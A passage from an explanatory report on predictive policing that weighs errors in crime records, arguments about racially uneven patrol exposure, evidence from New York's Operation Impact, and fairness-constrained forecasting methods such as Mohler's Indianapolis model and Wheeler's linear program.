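Police may also respond differently to the same change in crime depending on the neighborhood. In 2022, a team at the University of Chicago built a model that predicts violent and property crime a week ahead in areas about 1,000 feet across. For a 10 percent rise in crime in Chicago, the model predicted more arrests in wealthier neighborhoods and fewer in poorer ones.

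The team then looked for the same pattern in the city's records from 2014 to 2017. Between February and the summer, crime rose by similar percentages in rich and poor areas. Arrests per crime rose in the wealthier areas and fell elsewhere. The researchers suggest that when police are stretched, they shift resources from poorer neighborhoods to wealthier ones.

The researchers had no data on where officers were, so they could not observe this. Arrests per crime could also fall in poorer areas because summer crimes there are harder to solve. The team had arrest data only for Chicago. For seven other cities, it relied on a less direct sign, the model's prediction of fewer later crime reports in poorer areas after a rise in crime.

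If the explanation is right, police records may understate crime in poor neighborhoods when it is rising. This doesn't contradict the Oakland findings, because the Chicago analysis left out drug crimes. Police can make many drug arrests in a neighborhood and still give its robbery victims too little help.

### Checking the records against other sources

The best check on police records is a source with different errors. Homicide counts are the easiest to get. If one neighborhood has four times as many recorded robberies as another and about four times as many homicides, biased robbery records are a less likely explanation for the difference. Homicides are too rare to check individual blocks, so the comparison has to cover whole neighborhoods over several years. It also can't be used to check burglary records, since burglary may follow a different pattern.

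Hospital injury data can add many cases of violence missing from police records, because emergency rooms treat people with stab wounds and broken jaws whether or not they call the police. To make the data useful for checking a crime map, hospitals would have to ask where each injury happened, since patients' home addresses could put the violence in the wrong neighborhood. The data would also miss robberies without injuries and victims who did not seek care.

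Victim surveys cover more kinds of crime and include crimes that nobody reported. The American survey normally interviews about 240,000 people a year, but its published results do not cover individual neighborhoods. A city would need its own survey, with many more respondents per neighborhood than Bogotá's had and a question about where each crime occurred.

Residents' calls are useful for finding recording errors, because people make them before an officer decides what to write down. They still miss crimes that nobody reports, and several people may call about the same event. By combining calls with a survey, a city could see where the errors enter. Here is an invented example for burglary:

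| Source | Hilltop | Riverside | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglaries found by a victim survey | 200 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Burglaries that residents called about | 80 | 60 | 1.3 |
| Burglaries that police recorded | 76 | 42 | 1.8 |

Hilltop's residents called the police about only 40 percent of their burglaries, compared with 60 percent in Riverside, which made Hilltop look safer than it was. Police then recorded 95 percent of the burglaries that residents called about in Hilltop and 70 percent in Riverside. This second error largely canceled the first, so the final records are nearly right about the difference between the two neighborhoods, but only by luck. If a new policy led officers in Riverside to record every burglary that residents called about, the more complete records would make the map less accurate, because Hilltop would appear to have only about 1.3 times as many burglaries as Riverside.

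A city without a survey can at least look for areas with unusual records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a method that groups areas with similar patterns of recorded crime and compares each area's reporting profile with the others in its group. According to the paper, an unusual profile is not an estimate of missing crime. The method could also miss a problem shared by a whole group, such as low reporting throughout a city's immigrant neighborhoods.

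## Whether an accurate but uneven map is unfair, and what evening it out costs

A police department could correct every error in its crime records and still have a map that marks mostly Black neighborhoods. People who agree on all the facts about such a map may disagree about whether police should use it.

### The case for following victimization

The most likely victims of robbery and burglary in a residential hot spot are its residents. On this view, using a map to send officers to their blocks helps those who need it most, and spreading patrols evenly would leave them with less protection.

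The argument comes from a debate about racial profiling, which the philosopher Duncan Purves recounts in *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing*. Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 2004 that a policy may burden one group more than others if that group benefits overall. David Boonin added that Black Americans are victims of crime more often than other Americans, so they gain the most when crime falls. In 2015, Black people were 13 percent of the US population and 52 percent of the homicide victims whose race appeared in FBI data.

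The argument applies better to crime maps than to profiling. A driver whom police stop because of race may live miles from the crime they hope to prevent, but extra patrols put most of their benefits and burdens on the same few blocks. Within those blocks, though, the benefits and burdens may fall on different people. If patrols lead to fewer robberies of shopkeepers and more searches of teenage boys, Black residents as a group may benefit on balance even if the boys do not.

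### The case against unequal burdens

Purves argues that patrols can be unfair even if the map is accurate, crime falls and no officer is prejudiced. More patrols mean more encounters with police, and any encounter can end in a mistaken search, a wrongful arrest or an injury. Most of the people who run these risks have done nothing wrong. If they are disproportionately Black, the city is making innocent members of one racial group bear more of the risk for everyone's safety. People often object to racial profiling for the same reason.

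Purves answers the point about benefits by appealing to consent, using an example from the philosopher Jonathan Parry. An attacker is sawing through an elevator cable, and a bystander could save the passenger by shooting the attacker. The passenger, a committed pacifist, refuses to let anyone kill on their behalf. Parry concludes that the benefit to the passenger can't justify the shooting. If there are five passengers and only one accepts the rescue, the bystander may shoot, but only the benefit to that one passenger counts.

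On the same reasoning, a city that weighs the benefits of patrols against the burdens must leave out the benefits to residents who have reasonably refused them. Purves gives three reasons why many Black Americans could reasonably refuse:

- Institutions that have denied people in poor Black neighborhoods a fair share of society's benefits have a weaker claim on their cooperation.
- Police have a record of treating Black people worse.
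- Parents have a duty to protect their sons from encounters that could turn violent.

How much the consent argument matters depends on how many people refuse. Purves found no survey about predictive policing, but cites a 2020 Gallup poll in which 19 percent of Black Americans wanted police to spend less time in their area and 81 percent wanted them to spend the same amount or more. If only 19 percent refused, leaving out their benefits would change the verdict only where the benefits barely exceeded the burdens. But the 81 percent includes people who wanted no change and might not welcome extra patrols, and opinion on a heavily patrolled block may differ from the national average. The argument is a good reason to ask residents what they want, but it doesn't show that they would refuse.

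### Richardson on segregation as the root cause

In *Racial Segregation and The Data-Driven Society*, Rashida Richardson (2022) objects to taking the uneven distribution of crime as the starting point. She argues that segregation by law and private discrimination produced this distribution, and that software that treats location as neutral makes it look natural.

Richardson argues that crime maps show burglary, theft and vandalism because these happen at an address. Online fraud has more victims and corporate crime costs society more, she argues, but neither has a location that police can patrol, so no neighborhood gets a reputation for them. She also cites research suggesting that a heavy police presence can lower home values and speed up the departure of White residents. If so, patrols could make a city more segregated and its later crime maps more uneven.

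Richardson doubts that better algorithms can solve the problem, and gives Boston's schools as an example. The city adopted software to assign children to good schools close to home, but an evaluation found that it largely preserved the old inequalities because the good schools were unevenly spread. Similarly, if crime is much higher in Black neighborhoods, patrol software cannot choose blocks that give Black and White residents the same exposure to police and also put officers where most of the crime is.

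Richardson's other example is an $18 million Chicago project that began in 2017 and combined gunshot sensors, cameras and the forecasting program HunchLab. Police started in six districts with high gun violence and later added six more. Local officials received the project well, but she argues that its supporters overlooked that segregation contributed to the conditions behind the violence and that the city could have tackled segregation instead.

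The railroad studies support her central claim, at least for deadly violence. She goes too far when she writes that crime data show where police have the most contact with people rather than where crime occurs. That is largely true of drug arrests, but not of homicide or car theft. Because desegregating a city takes decades, her argument is also of little use to a commander assigning tonight's patrols, though it is more useful to a city council deciding whether to spend its next $18 million on patrol technology or on housing.

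### How much crime the patrols prevent

The case for allocating patrols by victimization depends on patrols reducing crime. A 2018 National Academies review, which Einarsson and colleagues quote, found strong evidence that hot spots policing reduces crime in the short term without simply pushing it into the surrounding area.

The effect of hot spots policing on crime varies a lot. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, list a study of Buenos Aires in which car theft fell by 75 percent where police were present after a terrorist attack. In Jersey City, New Jersey, crime fell by 45 percent at a prostitution site and by 58 percent at a drug market. These were intensive operations at a few places, so the 7.4 percent reduction from PredPol-style patrols in Los Angeles is probably a better guide to what officers achieve when they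 visit predicted boxes between calls.

It is less clear whether software improves on ordinary hot spots policing. Einarsson and colleagues cite some studies that found larger reductions in crime with software and others that found no advantage. They also cite a 2021 study by Jabri, which found that such systems reduced serious property and violent crime but had racially disproportionate effects on arrests, including arrests for lower-level offenses. The Los Angeles trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect of this kind.

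### Operation Impact in New York

New York's Operation Impact provides some of the best evidence on both benefits and harms. In January 2003, the police department sent about 1,500 new academy graduates to high-crime areas called impact zones and encouraged them to stop people and enforce laws against minor offenses. Commanders and analysts chose the zones from crime maps, without forecasting software, and revised them about every six months.

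From 2004 to 2012, 18.3 percent of Black students in the city's public elementary and middle schools lived in an impact zone at some point, compared with 14.6 percent of Hispanic students and 0.7 percent of White students. Black students were about 26 times as likely as White students to have lived in one.

*The Effects of Local Police Surges on Crime and Arrests* (MacDonald, Fagan and Geller, 2016) compared the zones with other block groups in the same precincts. It estimated that the program reduced reported crime by 12 percent, with robbery down 15 percent and burglary down 46 percent. Arrests rose by 53 percent. Crime also fell by about 7 percent in neighboring block groups, but robbery there rose by about 5 percent, so some robbers may have moved a few blocks away.

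MacDonald and colleagues then separated the stops by the reasons officers gave. Stops based on signs of a particular crime, such as an apparent drug deal or someone casing a building, were associated with less crime. But the largest increase was in stops for vaguer reasons, such as "furtive movements," and these had no measurable effect on crime.

Legewie and Fagan (2019), in *Aggressive Policing and the Educational Performance of Minority Youth*, studied how the program affected schoolchildren aged 9 to 15. When an area became an impact zone, they compared the change in its students' test scores with the change in areas that were zones at other times. This avoids comparing high-crime neighborhoods with ordinary ones.

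A school year in an impact zone lowered 15-year-old Black boys' reading scores by 0.15 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between Black and White students. Black boys aged 9 and 10 showed no effect, but the effect was modest at 12 and substantial from 13. The loss shrank over the two years after a zone closed but did not disappear. Math scores also fell, though somewhat less. Legewie and Fagan found no clear effect on Black girls or Hispanic students, and too few White and Asian students lived in the zones to study.

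Rising crime probably didn't cause the loss, even though police put zones where crime was high. Violent crime in the zones fell from almost 10 percent above the level in comparison areas to about 5 percent below it while the program ran. Violent crime also lowered scores for most groups of students, whereas the program harmed mainly older Black boys, the group police stopped most. Their attendance fell by only about a day a year, so missed school probably explains just part of the loss. Legewie and Fagan had no health data to test whether stress explained more of it.

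The two studies had different results for property crime. MacDonald and colleagues found that property felonies fell by about a quarter, but Legewie and Fagan found almost no change. The studies used different comparison areas, and Fagan worked on both, so the benefit is less certain than the 12 percent figure suggests.

Evidence from Operation Impact supports both sides of the ethical dispute. Extra officers reduced violent crime in mostly Black and Latino neighborhoods, but the program also harmed Black boys who lived there. A positive net benefit for Black residents as a group could hide that harm. However, the program was unusually aggressive, and Legewie and Fagan did not separate the effect of the officers' presence from the effect of their stops. Parking a marked car on a corner for fifteen minutes may do much less harm.

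### What an exposure limit leaves uncovered

A city that finds the disparity unacceptable can limit it, but some patrols will then go to places with less crime. The invented city described earlier has 20 mostly Black cells in the east and 80 mostly White cells in the west, and police can cover five cells. Without patrols, the four highest-crime cells in the east would have 100, 90, 80 and 70 crimes a year, and the four highest-crime cells in the west would have 75, 50, 40 and 30. No other cell would have more than 25.

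Without a limit, police choose the five cells with the most crime, four of them in the east. Evening out exposure means replacing eastern cells with western ones, starting with the cheapest swap:

| Eastern cells | Western cells | Black exposure | White exposure | Crimes in patrolled cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 16.25% | 2.19% | 415 |
| 3 | 2 | 12.5% | 3.13% | 395 |
| 2 | 3 | 8.75% | 4.06% | 355 |
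| 1 | 4 | 5% | 5% | 295 |

If the city allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points, police must make two swaps. The two cells they leave have 150 crimes and the two they add have 90, so the patrolled cells have 60 fewer crimes, a loss of 14 percent. Equal exposure requires a third swap, which raises the loss to 29 percent. Each swap loses more crimes than the one before (20, 40 and then 60) because police leave eastern cells with progressively more crime for western cells with progressively less. Partly reducing the disparity can therefore mean a much smaller loss than eliminating it.

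Suppose patrols prevent 10 percent of the crimes in the cells they cover, which is between the Los Angeles and New York estimates. With equal exposure, the three eastern cells that lose patrols have 24 more crimes a year and the three western cells that gain them have 12 fewer, so the city has 12 more crimes overall. If patrols also lead to 60 extra stops a year in each cell, the east has 180 fewer stops and the west has 180 more.

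Eastern residents therefore experience 24 more crimes and 180 fewer stops. People will call this a bad trade if they think of the crimes as armed robberies and the stops as brief conversations, but they may call it a good one if they think of stolen bicycles and rough searches. The arithmetic can't settle the matter, but it shows that people would have to weigh the harm of 24 crimes against the harm of 180 stops.

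### The Indianapolis model

Mohler and colleagues built a similar trade-off into a forecasting model and tested it on crime records from Indianapolis. They modified the self-exciting model so that the background rate in each 300-by-300-meter cell depends on the cell's past crime and on the numbers of White, Black and Hispanic residents in its block group. Every day, the model flags the 50 cells with the highest predicted crime.

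An ordinary model chooses the parameters that best fit past crimes, as measured by a quantity called the log-likelihood. The adjusted model instead maximizes

log-likelihood − χ Σ (pₘ − pₖ)²

Here pₘ and pₖ are the average daily exposures of two racial groups, and the sum runs over every pair of groups. The penalty is zero when exposure is equal. Otherwise, a computer search over the model's parameters accepts a worse fit to the crime data if the penalty falls by more than the fit worsens. The weight χ sets how much accuracy the search can give up to make exposure more equal. As a result, the model can rank a cell lower because of the race of the people who live around it.

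The researchers fitted both versions to data from 2012 and tested them on 2013. With the ordinary model, Hispanic residents got two to four times as much patrol per person as White residents, depending on the crime, and Black residents got 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. With the penalty, patrol was nearly even for robbery and car theft, but Black and Hispanic residents still got 20 to 35 percent more than White residents for aggravated assault and burglary. The penalty moved hot spots toward downtown and toward mostly White areas in the north and south of the city.

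Mohler and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the share of crimes in the flagged cells by the share of land those cells cover. The ordinary model scored 30 to 250 percent higher than the one adjusted to even out patrols. Both models flagged the same amount of land, so the adjusted model's cells contained 23 to 71 percent fewer crimes.

The adjusted model still scored between 6 and just over 15, where random patrol would score 1. The researchers suggest that this may beat human analysts, who scored below 3 in the Los Angeles part of their earlier trial. But scores vary too much from place to place for this comparison to mean much. In the Kent part of the same trial, the human analyst's score works out at about 68.

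The researchers were unsure whether the adjusted map was fairer. The penalty corrects an error if biased arrests make crime look high in minority neighborhoods, but it takes protection away from residents if they really are victims more often. Victims report most of the recorded cases of the four crimes in the test, so the second possibility seems more likely for much of the map.

PredPol did not adopt the change, although two of the researchers had co-founded the company and sat on its board. Its chief executive told The Markup (2021) that the adjusted version would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates." The accuracy figures support this argument for following victimization. But PredPol did not send the study to its police customers, on the grounds that it was academic work independent of the company. Those departments and the residents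 they served might have chosen differently, or settled for a smaller penalty.

### Wheeler's limit on who gets stopped

*Allocating Police Resources While Limiting Racial Inequality* (2020), by Andrew Wheeler, keeps the crime forecast the same and changes only which cells police target. In his example, one hot spot has 30 predicted crimes, and about 90 percent of the people police stop there are minorities. Another has 28 predicted crimes, and about 50 percent of the people stopped there are minorities. A department that wants to reduce racial disparities could choose the second, which has only two fewer predicted crimes.

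A computer can make such choices for a whole city. In a simple version, it chooses 20 cells to maximize

Σ cᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ sᵢmᵢxᵢ ≤ L × Σ sᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the department patrols cell i and 0 if not, cᵢ is the cell's predicted crime, sᵢ is the expected number of stops there and mᵢ is the minority share of those stops. L is the highest minority share of stops the department will accept across all the chosen cells. Wheeler, in *An example of soft constraints in linear programming*, calls this limit a hard constraint because no solution may break it. The Indianapolis penalty is a soft constraint, which allows a large disparity if the gain in accuracy is big enough.

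Wheeler applied the method to New York, using 500-meter cells and 12 years of violent crime data. Minorities were about 70 percent of the city's population and 90 percent of the people police stopped. In 19 of the 20 cells with the most violence, that second share was at least 95 percent. When he limited it to 80 percent, the chosen cells had about 55 percent as much crime as the original 20.

That is a lot to give up for a limit that still leaves minorities overrepresented. The limit also affects only patrols in those 20 cells, not stops in the rest of the city. Wheeler thinks full equality would usually require giving up too much, and that a department could more realistically promise not to make its current disparity worse.

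His measure uses past stops to predict who will be stopped, so if officers have unfairly singled out minorities in a mostly White area, that area will look like a poor choice for reducing disparity. Counting residents, as the Indianapolis model does, avoids this problem but misses visitors.

### Removing inputs linked to race

The debiasing method for SoundThinking's ResourceRouter, which Purves helped to develop, is meant to preserve accuracy. An input that contributes a lot to the forecast can stay only if its link to race is weak. The developers remove inputs and retrain the model until every remaining input meets this standard, accuracy has fallen by more than 10 percent, or they have completed five rounds.

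The model stayed about as accurate as before, but this doesn't show that the method can even out patrols with less loss of accuracy than the other two. Mohler's and Wheeler's methods lost accuracy because they moved patrols to places with less crime, while this one may have left patrols where they were. Einarsson and colleagues also argue that removing crime data just because they correlate with race would be a mistake if independent evidence shows that crime really is higher where one group lives.

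### Changing what happens in the flagged cell

A city can also keep the map but change what it sends to the marked places. This could reduce the harm to residents without taking officers away from victims.

One option is to shorten the visits. ResourceRouter shows officers a 15-minute timer in each patrol area and can block an area for a while after a visit, so officers have to go elsewhere. Its designers rely on a 1995 study by Koper, who found that visits of 10 to 15 minutes gave the largest reduction in crime. If that holds generally, an officer who stays for an hour adds to residents' exposure with little extra benefit.

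Departments can also make fewer discretionary stops and arrests. The New York results suggest that police could have dropped many of the stops based on vague suspicion without losing the reduction in crime. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* reports a randomized trial at hot spots in three cities. Some officers were trained in procedural justice, which means treating people with respect, listening to them and explaining decisions. The trained officers made over 60 percent fewer arrests than the untrained officers, and residents of their hot spots were less likely to say that police harassed people and used too much force. Training did little to change whether residents saw the police as legitimate, so better conduct may take longer to earn trust.

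*Does Hot Spots Policing Inevitably Lead to Unfair and Abusive Police Practices* argues that police can reduce crime at hot spots and keep residents' support. It also uses New York's stops to show that a department can just as easily focus aggressive tactics on the same places. The forecast does not determine which approach a department chooses.

Purves prefers problem-oriented policing, in which officers look for the cause of repeated crime at a place and try to remove it. If thieves use a broken gate to get into a parking garage, repairing the gate may prevent more thefts than driving past every night, and it doesn't involve searching anyone. Purves cites a 2010 review by Weisburd and colleagues, who found that this approach significantly reduced crime and disorder.

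Repairs and other changes to buildings and land have been tested less consistently. Brunson and colleagues cite evidence on problem properties, but the effects of some other projects are harder to judge. In Newark, officials used risk terrain maps to choose city-owned vacant lots and turn them into public spaces with playgrounds. Joel Caplan, who helped develop the mapping method, could not give The Markup (2023) any figures on how those projects had affected crime. Atlantic City combined extra police with security improvements by city agencies and local groups, and crime in 2017 was 36 percent lower than the year before. There was no comparison city, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the police, the improvements or something else.

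There is less evidence on sending social services to hot spots. *Race, Crime, and Police Interaction* suggests that focusing on places may reduce racial disparities in police contact, but calls for more research on how police can work with city agencies and community groups in those places. A city could test this approach with the forecasts it already has by randomly assigning flagged cells to either a service team or the usual patrol, then comparing crime, stops and residents' opinions in the two groups.
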